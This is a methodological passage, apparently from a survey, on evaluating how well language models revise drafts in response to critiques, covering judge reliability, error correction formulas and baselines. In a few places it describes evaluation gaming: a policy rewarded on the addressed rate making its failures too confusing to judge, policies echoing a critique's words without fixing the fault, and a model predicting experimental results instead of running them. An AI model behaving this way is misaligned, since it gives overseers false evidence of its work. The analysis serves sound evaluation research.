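Conceptual criticisms make up 23% of the total but only about 11% of the clear verdicts. A rate based on clear verdicts therefore mostly reflects concrete criticisms. Counting only clear verdicts also raises the share of refuted criticisms from 15.0% to 34.2%.

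The model could uphold a criticism that something was missing by searching for it and not finding it, but a search can't show that a number in a table is wrong or that a proof fails. The researchers acknowledge that correct criticisms of such errors end up judged partial or unclear, so 34.2% is probably too high an estimate of how often reviewers were wrong. An addressed rate could be distorted in a similar way. If a judge easily recognises added sentences but struggles to recognise repaired arguments, dropping unclear cases favours the policy that is better at adding sentences.

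Dropping unclear cases also rewards a policy for making its failures hard to judge, if the rate is used as a reward in training. Suppose a policy resolves 60 of 100 issues. If it makes 20 of its 40 failures too confusing to judge, its rate rises from 60% to 75% with no extra fixes. Counting unclear cases as "no" removes this incentive, but it also penalises the policy when the critique is vague or the judge lacks the knowledge to decide.

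### Cases left out of a published rate

The addressed rate in *LLM-REVal* shows how much these choices can matter. The study's two readers agreed that 81 of the 117 issues they examined had improved. Issues that reviewers raised again after the revision counted as not improved, although the readers didn't examine them.

The researchers then excluded 56 of the repeated issues because no edit to the text could resolve them. These were requests for new figures, models or comparisons with other methods. The model that wrote the papers predicted its experimental results instead of running experiments, so it couldn't have supplied a genuine comparison. The published rate, which leaves these issues out, is 81 out of 174, or 46.55%. Including them would lower the rate to 81 out of 230, or 35.2%.

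The appendix lists 133 repeated issues and 117 others, which leaves 194 after the exclusion, not 174. On those counts the rate is 41.8%, or 32.4% if the 56 excluded issues are counted. The totals would agree if there were 113 repeated issues, so a typing error is possible.

The revision clearly didn't resolve the 56 issues, so they aren't really unclear cases. Excluding them makes sense when measuring how well a policy edits text, but not when measuring how much of a review it dealt with. The appendix mentions the exclusion only for repeated issues. These had all already counted as failures, so excluding them could only raise the rate. Some of the other 117 issues may also have been requests for new experiments.

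The 36 issues that the readers examined but didn't mark as improved include those on which they disagreed. The published figures don't include the number of these split votes, though it would have been easy to report. If all 36 were split votes, counting them as improved would raise the rate from 46.6% to 67.2%, but the true number is probably lower.

### Whether to let judges answer "unclear"

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue against forcing a verdict on questions that have several reasonable answers. A model that must choose has to pick one meaning of a contested word, and its choice then looks like a simple application of the rules. The verdict also hides that the case was borderline. One of their examples is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to find library books depicting "sex acts". If the answer about the Bible, a borderline case, is only yes or no, nobody is prompted to ask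 whether the category makes sense.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also discuss an experiment by He and colleagues, in which several judge models applied Anthropic's written principles to the same scenarios. The judges disagreed about what would benefit humanity in 85% of scenarios. He and colleagues proposed making the rules more precise until the disagreement disappeared. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see the disagreement as a sign that several answers are defensible. They would be more worried if all the judges had agreed, because that would suggest a single correct reading. Evaluators of revisions face the same choice. They could define "more professional" as "without contractions" and get near-perfect agreement, but they still wouldn't know whether the revision did what the user wanted.

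The argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't measure how often forced verdicts cause harm. It also accepts that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful. Many issues counted in an addressed rate are clear enough to judge on one reading, such as whether the model put a WHERE clause back in a command.

The argument for forcing a verdict is that a judge can use "unclear" to avoid hard work. Checking a long revision for a subtle fix takes effort, and "unclear" is never wrong. If the judge uses the label mainly for difficult issues, the addressed rate for the remaining issues describes the easy ones. The 28 clear samples that the model in Kikuta's study had rejected as borderline are consistent with this, although Kikuta deliberately accepted losing some good samples to get a cleaner dataset. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence against it. They turned 25 sentences from a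 paper into criticisms that the paper lacked that content. The model checked each criticism against that paper, where it should be refuted, and against an unrelated paper, where it should be upheld. It gave the right verdict in 48 of the 50 checks, so it didn't overuse "unclear" when the answer was plain. But the test contained no difficult cases, where avoidance is more likely.

Judges may also ignore the unsure option. Kikuta asked a human annotator to check 100 of a model judge's verdicts and answer yes, no or unsure for each. The results contain no separate count of unsure answers, so either the annotator never used the option or Kikuta merged those answers with another label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that training tends to penalise hedging, which may make language models avoid the option.

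Without an "unclear" option, a reviewer will still meet unclear cases, and the default answer determines how they are counted. In a pared-down version of the reviewer's instructions in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, the reviewer must answer "MISSTEP" for a genuine error and "PASS" otherwise, so a step that the reviewer can't assess passes. With the opposite default, it would count as an error.

Researchers can also find unclear cases without asking the judge how sure it is. Kikuta ran the model judge three times on each case and took the majority verdict. The human annotator agreed with 91 of the 96 unanimous verdicts but only two of the four split ones. Four cases are too few to prove much, but split votes are an easy way to pick cases to recheck. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts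 differ, the case goes to the people who wrote the policy, who may need to clarify it. Neither method catches mistakes that the judge makes every time.

An evaluator can combine the two approaches. The judge gives its best guess, yes or no, for every issue, and separately flags the cases where another answer would be reasonable and says why. The rate then covers every issue, because the judge can't skip the hard ones. The flags provide the range, and they also show which cases to send to an expert and which critiques to rewrite.

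## How reliable the judges are

A judge that gives a firm yes or no can still be wrong. To find out how often, researchers have people label a sample of the same cases and compare the two sets of labels. Their conclusion depends on the statistic they use and on how closely the sample resembles the rest of the study.

### Four ways to compare labels

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which the judge and the human give the same label. It overstates how reliable a judge is when one label is much more common than the other. If humans judge that 91% of revisions resolve their issue, a judge that always answers yes without reading the revisions will agree with them 91% of the time.

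Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large evaluation of model judges, uses the standard formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own share of yes answers but assigned them at random. It is 50% if both say yes half the time, and 83.6% (0.91² + 0.09²) if both say yes 91% of the time.

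The other two measures treat the human label as the truth and separate the two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of resolved issues that the judge labels yes. Specificity is the share of unresolved issues that it labels no.

The table shows two invented checks of 100 issues each, with the same raw agreement.

| | Yes and no equally common | Yes much more common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 44 | 85 |
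| Judge says yes, human says no | 6 | 6 |
| Judge says no, human says yes | 6 | 6 |
| Both say no | 44 | 3 |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 93% |
| Specificity | 88% | 33% |

Some researchers regard a low kappa on lopsided data as an artefact. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. In the right-hand column, PABAK would be 0.76 and AC1 0.86, which both look reassuring, but this judge accepted six of the nine failures. The low kappa correctly indicated a problem, although nine failures are too few to measure specificity well.

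Kappa also depends on how common each label is, even if the judge's accuracy on each label stays the same. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity gets a kappa of 0.80 if half of the issues are resolved, but only 0.43 if 95% are. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies, but that median mixes datasets with different shares of each label. In one study it covers, raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa 0.59 on the same data. Publishing the four counts avoids the problem, because readers can calculate any of these statistics from them.

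### Human checks of the judge

Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked their judge on planted errors and on real user feedback. For the planted errors, annotators labelled 110 samples and set aside 16 on subjects they didn't know well enough. Kappa on the other 94 was 0.81. For the real feedback, they labelled 65 samples and set aside two, and kappa on the other 63 was 0.24.

The samples are small, but the drop is probably real. If the checked samples had about the same share of yes answers as the full datasets, a rough calculation gives 95% intervals of 0.67 to 0.95 for planted errors and 0 to 0.5 for real feedback.

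The most likely cause is that the judge has the fix for a planted error, while a real user may never say what was wrong. The judge and the annotator then each have to infer the fault, and they may pick different ones.

A different base rate is a weaker explanation for the drop in kappa. Averaged over both policies, with and without feedback, the judge's verdict was yes for about three-quarters of the revisions of planted errors and about 60% of those based on real feedback. The second figure is closer to an even split, which should raise kappa. The base rate could explain the drop only if the 63 checked cases were much more lopsided than the dataset they came from.

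The raw agreement implied by a kappa of 0.24 depends on how often the raters say yes. If both say yes 60% of the time, raw agreement is about 64%. If both say yes 89% of the time, which is the judge's rate for the stronger policy with feedback, it is about 85%.

It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the judge's errors, since two people who read the same vague complaint may disagree too. In Sun and colleagues' study of code review, two people working from detailed guidelines reached a kappa between 0.67 and 0.76. If two annotators had reached only 0.3 on the real feedback, the judge would be nearly as good as a second person, and the low agreement would be due to the question. Having two people label the same 63 cases would show whether the problem is the judge or the question.

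The kappa of 0.81 leaves out the 15% of the sample that was too technical for the annotators, and those cases may also be harder for the judge. The annotators also could not rule out regressions, so a new error that both they and the judge overlook counts as agreement, and one that only the judge finds counts as the judge's mistake. The kappa therefore shows that the judge can recognise a requested fix, but gives little evidence of whether it notices new errors elsewhere.

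Kikuta got a much better result with real requests on a related question, whether two edit requests would lead to the same edit. A human annotator who hadn't seen the model judge's verdicts agreed with it on 93 of 100 pairs, for a kappa of 0.86 (95% interval 0.76 to 0.96). On the four pairs where the judge's three votes split, they agreed on only two (50%, interval 15% to 85%).

This suggests that real requests can be judged at least somewhat reliably. Kikuta's judge worked from a list of required changes for each request, which removes much of the vagueness. It also compared two short requests, which is easier than finding a change in a long revised document.

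Kikuta's sample of 100 pairs contained 50 that the judge had labeled a match and 50 that it had not. Such a sample gives a good estimate of how often each label is right (92% for matches and 94% for non-matches here). But the judge's sensitivity in the sample, 46 out of 49 or 94%, is too high for the full benchmark, where matches are rarer. Across the eight models tested, the judge found a match in about 25% of cases on average. Out of 1,000 such cases, it would label 250 a match, of which 230 would be right, and 750 a non-match, of which 45 would be missed matches. Its sensitivity would then be 230 out of 275, or 84%. An evaluator who picks cases by the judge's label has to reweight them in this way before using the sensitivity or specificity.

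### Agreement among judges is not accuracy

Because human labels are expensive, one alternative is to ask several models and trust the verdict they share. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether making model judges agree more with each other also makes them agree more with people. Five models from three companies scored texts against written criteria. The researchers found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them more clearly, without using any human labels. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

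They ran the test on three datasets that already had human ratings. They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but handles more than two raters.

| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 | −0.007, no detectable change |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.012, no detectable change | −0.023, not significant after correction for multiple tests |
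| USR (dialogue) | +0.027, below the preset threshold of 0.05 | +0.005, no detectable change |

Clearer criteria raised agreement among the judges on only one of the three datasets, SummEval, and did not bring them closer to the experts there. The control edits left agreement on SummEval almost unchanged, so the rise came specifically from rewriting the disputed clauses. Han and Kim argue that a model rewriting an ambiguous clause has to choose one reading without information about which one the human raters had in mind. All five judges then apply that reading, which may be wrong. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses and a small set of human labels to decide how to resolve them.

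The result doesn't prove that clarification never helps, because the study didn't test whether the effect was close enough to zero to ignore. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote each clause only once, and it was also one of the judges, along with two other models from the same company.

Judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how the errors of ten model judges were related and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. That sounds low, but it means that the ten judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for this is:

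effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. With r at 0.21, the result never exceeds 4.8, however many judges vote. The dependence between judges was even stronger among the most accurate frontier models, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another until the researchers allowed for shared errors.

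Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they had more time to reason. If all the judges on a panel share an error, only labels from outside the panel can reveal it.

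### Mistakes judges make

Some of the judges' mistakes come from matching words instead of substance. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) had a model judge mark answers to questions about photographs against a checklist. Four model judges agreed closely on 250 answers (alpha = 0.867). Human annotators rated how appropriate the main judge's verdicts were, and their ratings correlated strongly with its scores (0.82). The researchers traced most cases of low agreement to superficial keyword matching or excessive leniency.

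The same thing can easily happen with revisions. For example, a critic might write that a report never explains why its survey sample is so small, and the revision might add, "The sample size was small, which is a limitation." The added sentence uses the critic's terms but doesn't explain why the sample is small.

Requiring the judge to quote its evidence doesn't fully solve this. Choi and colleagues' judge already had to quote a line from the answer for every checklist item.

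A stricter matching rule deals with the problem more directly. In *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) count two criticisms of a scientific paper as the same only if both the alleged failure and the condition that would resolve it match. A complaint that Theorem 1 lacks a proof of Lemma 2 is different from a complaint that the same theorem lacks an analysis of the convergence rate. A judge of revisions could likewise write down what would resolve the issue before reading the revision. For the survey, that would be a reason for the small sample, which the new sentence doesn't give.

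Zhang and colleagues also used two judges, and added a third when the two disagreed. All three were versions of GPT-5.6, so the first two could make the same error, and the third would not be used to check it. The researchers describe the panel as a repeatable measurement, not objective truth. They used the matching rule to evaluate their review system, but that does not show that the rule makes judges more accurate.

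Judges make another kind of mistake when a request is to avoid something. One HealthBench criterion passes an answer only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. In a preliminary test, Han and Kim gave the judges an answer that consisted entirely of such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer failed but still returned "met". GPT-6 Luna returned the same wrong verdict without an explanation. A judge could make the same mistake with a critique such as "stop mentioning the price".

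Han and Kim caught this because they tried every judge on 30 made-up cases, half clearly good and half clearly bad, before the main experiment. Anyone evaluating revisions can do the same with obvious fixes and obvious failures for each common type of request, including deletions. This check takes little work and finds gross errors, but it doesn't test how a judge handles subtle cases.

Asking judges to explain their verdicts has not reliably improved them. In Han and Kim's study, verdicts made with the official HealthBench grading prompt, which includes a request for an explanation, agreed less with physicians' verdicts than those made with the plain criteria (0.62 against 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement). The comparison was exploratory and the prompts differed in other ways, so the explanation may not have caused the difference.

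### Correcting the rate

An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the addressed rate even without knowing which labels are wrong. The judge says yes to most of the resolved issues and, by mistake, to some of the unresolved ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

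Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, and its verdicts give an addressed rate of 80%. The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1), which is 0.50 / 0.65, or 76.9%.

The correction is small here because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel. They cancel exactly at a true rate of 85.7%. Below that, the observed rate is higher than the true rate, and the difference grows as the true rate falls. A policy that resolves 40% of issues would get an observed rate of 56%, and one that resolves 80% would get 82%. The real gap of 40 points shrinks to 26 because the judge's errors multiply every true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.65 here.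 A judge that is equally unreliable for both policies therefore understates the difference between them.

The corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons. The evaluator has judged a limited number of revisions and has estimated the judge's error rates from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues' interval covers both, based on this variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

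The observed rate is p, the corrected rate is t, and n is the number of judged revisions. Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which the evaluator estimated from m₁ cases that humans labeled resolved and m₀ cases that they labeled unresolved.

Suppose the 80% in the example came from 1,000 revisions, and the judge's error rates came from 100 resolved and 50 unresolved cases labeled by humans. Before correction, the 95% interval is about 77.5% to 82.5%, which excludes the corrected rate of 76.9%. After correction, it is about 69% to 85%. Judging an unlimited number of revisions would reduce the margin only from 7.8 points to 6.8, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 150 human labels.

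In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. That example is unusually favourable because its corrected rate is zero, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off. The judge in the earlier example would need nearly 300 labels, split evenly between resolved and unresolved cases, for an interval of that width. Lee and colleagues also suggest labelling about ten cases of each kind first, then using the results to decide which kind needs more labels.

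Other methods use the human labels more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference, for example, measures the average difference between human and judge labels on a sample and uses it to adjust the judge's rate for the whole dataset. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested several such methods against each other on real model comparisons. When the judge was substantially biased, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value, whereas the corrected ones contained it about 90% of the time and were still narrow.

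Lee and colleagues point out that some of these methods go wrong when the labelled sample differs from the test data. Their own correction still works if the share of resolved issues differs, because it uses only the judge's two error rates. But those error rates must be the same in the test data as in the labelled sample, and often they won't be. Given Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results for planted errors and real feedback, an evaluator should not use a judge's specificity on planted errors to correct a rate for real complaints. Error rates that vary with the difficulty of the case remain an open problem for the more efficient methods too.

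### When the judge errs more on one side of a comparison

Most studies use the addressed rate to compare two groups of revisions, or *arms*, such as revisions written with the critique and revisions written without it. If the judge's error rates differ between the arms, the comparison can show an effect that doesn't exist.

Suppose a policy really resolves 70% of issues in both arms, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 in both. Its specificity is 0.60 for revisions written with the critique and 0.80 for the others. The observed rates are:

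- **With the critique:** 0.95 × 70% + 0.40 × 30% = 78.5%
- **Without the critique:** 0.95 × 70% + 0.20 × 30% = 72.5%

The critique appears to help by six points, though it made no difference. Correcting both rates with the judge's average specificity of 0.70 gives 74.6% and 65.4%, which increases the false effect to more than nine points. Only correcting each arm with its own error rates would remove it.

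Such a difference in specificity is plausible, because only a policy that has read the critique can repeat its words. It tends to do so even when it fails to fix the fault, and a judge that matches keywords will accept some of those failures.

The error can also hide a real gain. In a worked example in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a change to a system raises its true pass rate by two points, to 65%. If the judge is three points less sensitive to the changed system's outputs, the measured pass rate falls by a quarter of a point. Small gains are the easiest to hide. With a true rate of 70% in both arms, a specificity gap of 20 points creates a false effect of six points, and even a gap of 80 points would create only 24. The false effect is larger when most revisions fail, because the judge has more failures to accept by mistake. At a true rate of 30%, the same 20-point gap creates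 a false effect of 14 points.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) found this kind of distortion in a real comparison. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. Follow-up prompts then put different kinds of pressure on them, and an automatic scorer labelled whether each reply made an unsupported claim. In a balanced check of 288 replies, the scorer agreed with a reference rater 92% of the time. But its false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) ranged from 2.6% for one prompt to 33.3% for another. These rates rest on only 20 to 40 negative cases per prompt, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

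In a second check, which gives stronger evidence, Crayton had the reference rater label the replies to several prompts for each of 300 combinations of model and question. A prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one under the scorer's labels, but 2.3 points more under the reference rater's, with an interval that included zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both sets of labels. The study shows how much a result can depend on the scorer, but it doesn't establish which scorer was right, because the reference rater was also a language model.

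Crayton also tried the correction formula with separate error rates for each prompt. For one comparison, the difference was 11.3 points according to the scorer and 7.0 according to the reference rater. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, which is too wide to be useful. The error rates came from only 48 replies per prompt.

More labels would narrow the interval, but when addressed rates are high, few of the labeled revisions will be failures. Crayton estimates that detecting a ten-point difference in false-positive rates takes about 292 failures in each arm. If a policy resolves 90% of issues, an evaluator would have to label about 2,900 randomly chosen revisions per arm to find that many.

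A judge's error rate can also differ between policies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to grade other models' answers to test questions. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It understated the accuracy of stronger models. A critique that names the fix should reduce this problem, since the judge no longer relies only on its own answer, but a complaint such as "Nope" does nothing to reduce it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judge and the stronger of their two policies were both Gemini models, so the comparison between the policies should be read with more caution than the results for either one.

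Crayton recommends checking the difference between arms directly, on matched cases. An evaluator of revisions could have people label both revisions of a few hundred drafts, without telling them which was written with the critique. These labels give a direct estimate of the gain, and comparing it with the judge's estimate for the same drafts shows how far the judge distorts it. The same design works for a policy before and after training, if people label revisions from both versions.

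## What the policy would have fixed without the critique

Even an accurate addressed rate can be high for a policy that makes little use of critiques, because a second attempt repairs many faults anyway. If the policy would have repaired 86 of 100 faults without the critiques, an addressed rate of 86% is no evidence that it used them.

The *no-critique baseline* measures how much the policy repairs on its own. The policy revises the same draft without seeing the critique, and the judge checks that revision against the critique anyway. Subtracting the baseline gives the gain from the critique:

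gain from the critique = addressed rate with the critique − no-critique baseline

The baseline depends heavily on the kind of fault. Anyone who knows the programming language can spot a broken command, but if a critic wants a story to end differently, a policy that hasn't seen the critique can satisfy them only by luck.

### An experiment with planted errors

The study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues was built around this comparison. The 500 questions were mainly on software, mathematics and logic, and OpenAI's o3 model had answered them. Gemini 3 Flash planted the four errors in separate copies of each answer, which gave 2,000 flawed drafts:

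- **Reversed cause:** the draft claims that higher interest rates forced inflation up, when inflation had forced the central bank to raise rates.
- **Crucial omission:** the command to delete inactive users loses its WHERE clause.
- **Swapped entity:** the draft imports the wrong programming library.
- **Reversed logic:** the draft allows an installation only if the user is *not* an administrator.

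Human checkers examined 64 of these drafts and found that 92% were clearly wrong.

Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, revised the drafts. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked every revision against the feedback, including revisions the policy wrote without that feedback.

| Faults | Policy | With feedback | Without feedback | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 86.3% | 9.3 points |
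| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 80.8% | 49.2% | 31.6 points |
| Real feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 70% | 19 points |
| Real feedback | Qwen3-8B | 53% | 26% | 27 points |

The paper's tables and text give different figures for Qwen3-8B on planted errors. The table above uses the figures from the paper's tables, which match the average of its results for the four kinds of error. The paper's text gives 77.9% and 42.7%, a gain of 35.2 points. The rates for real feedback are less reliable because the judge agreed poorly with people on that feedback.

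Gemini repaired most of the planted errors without any feedback, so its 95.6% with feedback doesn't show that it used the feedback almost perfectly. The task may have been unusually easy for Gemini, since the same model had planted the errors.

The researchers also damaged answers to 250 creative-writing prompts but left them out of the main results, because only 59% of a sample of 32 were actually wrong. Their combined figures imply that Gemini made the requested change in about 59% of these cases without feedback and over 99% with it, a gain of about 41 points and more than four times the gain on the difficult questions. Many of the requests concerned changes that had done no harm, so without feedback nothing prompted the policy to undo them.

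A low baseline leaves room for a large gain but doesn't guarantee one. In a smaller test on about 400 planted errors, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had a baseline of 48.5%, close to Qwen3-8B's. With feedback it reached only 54.7%.

The wording of the revision prompt also affects the baseline. Without feedback, the policy had to look for "specific gaps, inaccuracies, or tone shifts". With feedback, it had to identify how the answer had failed to meet the criteria or the feedback. An instruction to look for inaccuracies may help the policy find a planted error, while a mention of tone may lead it to polish the prose. Using identical instructions and adding only the critique would remove this difference.

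### Counting the same drafts twice

Each draft is revised once with feedback and once without, so an evaluator can count how often the feedback changed the outcome. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report that Gemini fixed 205 planted errors with feedback but not without it. If the judge assessed all 2,000 cases under both conditions, the published rates also show, to within a case or two, how many errors Gemini fixed both times, only without feedback, and neither time.

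| | Fixed without feedback | Not fixed without feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed with feedback | 1,707 | 205 | 1,912 |
| Not fixed with feedback | 19 | 69 | 88 |
| Total | 1,726 | 274 | 2,000 |

Gemini fixed 186 more errors with feedback than without it. It fixed 205 errors only when it had feedback, so it must have fixed about 19 only when it had none. The feedback may have diverted Gemini from those 19 errors, or the two revisions may have differed by chance.

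Gemini failed to fix 274 errors unaided, and with feedback it fixed 205 of them, or 75%. The table therefore yields three figures, each of which answers a different question:

- A user who has reported a fault wants to know how likely the policy is to fix it. The answer is 95.6%.
- A company deciding whether to collect feedback wants to know how many more faults it would fix than a plain request to revise. The answer is 9.3 in every 100.
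- A researcher studying whether the policy can use feedback should look at the cases where it needed some. There, it succeeded 75% of the time.

A comparison between models can reverse depending on whether it uses the points gained or the share of failures fixed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit far more from feedback, which is true in percentage points. On real feedback, Qwen3-8B gained 27 points and Gemini gained 19. But Qwen3-8B had failed to resolve about 740 of the 1,000 cases unaided, and it resolved 274 of those (37%) with feedback. Gemini had failed on about 300 and resolved 215 of those (72%) with feedback. The smaller model gained more because it had more failures to fix, even though it was much less likely to use a comment it needed.

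The same calculation doesn't work for Qwen3-8B on planted errors. The paper reports that the model fixed 574 errors only with feedback, but a gain of 31.6 points over 2,000 cases would require at least 632. Either the judge assessed fewer than 2,000 cases in that comparison, or one of the figures is wrong. The numbers for Gemini are consistent with 2,000 cases but don't prove that the judge assessed them all.

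The 75% probably overstates the effect of the feedback somewhat. Language models usually give a different answer each time, so another unaided revision would have fixed some of the 274 failures. An evaluator can estimate how many by running the no-critique arm twice.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a similar test on cases that Gemini had fixed only with feedback. They had Gemini revise the failed, unaided version again, once with the feedback and once without. In 123 cases, the second revision fixed the error with feedback but not without it. If they started from the same 205 cases, at least 60% of those errors remained after two unaided revisions, so most of the effect wasn't due to luck.

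### Testing whether the gain is real

A test of the gain should use the pairs. McNemar's test, the standard choice for paired yes-or-no results, counts only the cases in which one revision succeeded and the other failed. Gemini's table has 224 of these. If feedback made no difference, about 112 should fall on each side. The actual split of 205 to 19 is far too lopsided to be due to chance.

The paired counts also give a narrower margin of error:

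standard error of the gain = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here b is the number of cases fixed only with the critique, c is the number fixed only without it, and n is the number of pairs. For Gemini, the 95% interval is 7.9–10.7 points. Treating the two arms as unrelated samples would widen it to 7.5–11.1 points.

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent, but they often aren't. The 2,000 drafts come from only 500 questions, and if Gemini performs poorly on a question's subject, it may miss all four errors planted in the answer. Critiques that raise several issues cause the same problem, because rewriting one section can address five issues at once.

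The formula for related judges also applies here. The effective number of issues is n / (1 + (m − 1) × r), where n is the total number of issues, m is the number per draft, and r is the correlation between results for issues in the same draft. If 100 drafts have eight issues each and r is 0.3, the 800 issues carry about as much information as 258 independent ones, and an interval calculated as if all 800 were independent is too narrow by almost half.

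A simple remedy is to resample whole drafts. The evaluator draws drafts at random with replacement, keeps all of each draft's issues and both of its revisions, and recalculates the gain. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the gain varies. Adding drafts reduces this variation more reliably than adding issues to the same drafts.

### Replacing the critique with something else

A gain over the no-critique baseline could come from the critique's specific content, from the signal that the draft has a fault, or from the added text in the prompt. Other controls test these explanations by giving the policy a substitute for the critique.

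| Control | What the policy receives | What the comparison removes |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | The draft and a request to revise it | The benefit of a second pass |
| Bare complaint | The draft and a remark such as "Wrong." | The benefit of knowing that there is a fault |
| Generic critique | The draft and the same general advice for every case | The benefit of being urged to improve |
| Shuffled critique | The draft and a critique of a different draft | The effect of a critique's style and typical content |
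| Fresh attempts | Only the original task, with the same computing budget | The benefit of extra computation |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues report results for all three of their simulated comments, including the bare complaint.

| Feedback on planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
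| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The bare complaint raised the rate by 3.4 points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen3-8B, about a third of the full gain in each case. The rest of the gain required information about the fault. For Qwen3-8B, nearly half of the gain appeared only when the comment supplied the solution, so much of its success may come from copying a correction into the right place.

These steps are imprecise, partly because the two middle rows cover only 100 questions for each kind of error, while the others cover all 500. Gemini's 3.4-point gain is barely larger than the margin of error. Separate results in the paper's appendix give lower rates for Gemini, 84.9% with the bare complaint and 81.7% without feedback, but nearly the same gain. In those results, the complaint lowered the rate for reversed causes by 5.2 points. The drop could be chance, or a policy given only "Nope" as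 feedback may change a sentence that was right.

### Generic and shuffled critiques

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, show why a no-critique baseline may not be enough. They compared revision without a critique to revision with critiques from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Across five tasks, including planning meetings, solving logic puzzles and speeding up programs, the critiques raised the average score by 3.7 to 11.1 points on each task's own scale.

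The researchers conclude that extra computation alone can't explain the benefit. But writing the critique also takes extra computation. They also didn't test whether an irrelevant critique would have helped, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a critique's content from the effect of receiving any critique. The content probably did matter, since people who graded a sample of the tiny model's critiques of logic puzzles found 64% of them free of misleading advice.

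Comparisons with a generic critique and a shuffled one can separate the fixes a critique causes from those the policy would have made without it. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, used both in a test on WritingBench, a set of varied writing tasks. Qwen3-8B revised the same drafts under four conditions, with the same instructions and evaluator. The generic critique was always the same request for better correctness, clarity, relevance and overall quality. For the shuffled condition, the researchers randomly reassigned the critiques so that no draft received its own.

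| What the policy received | Score after revision | Change from the draft (72.33) |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| Generic critique | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| Shuffled critique | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| The draft's own critique | 75.11 | +2.78 |

About a third of the improvement with the right critique also occurred without any critique, and general advice added almost nothing more. The right critique beat the best control by 1.77 points. This is good evidence that its specific content mattered, although the researchers give no margins of error for the four scores.

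The shuffled critique did worse than no critique, presumably because some of its advice made the draft worse. A policy that receives notes on a martial-arts story while revising a product comparison may act on them. The real critique's gain is therefore 2.23 points over the shuffled critique, compared with 1.81 over no critique, and part of the larger gain is harm from bad advice. Shuffling among drafts of the same type would make the wrong critique less obviously irrelevant, but also more likely to fit by accident, because many reports need better evidence and many stories need a stronger ending.

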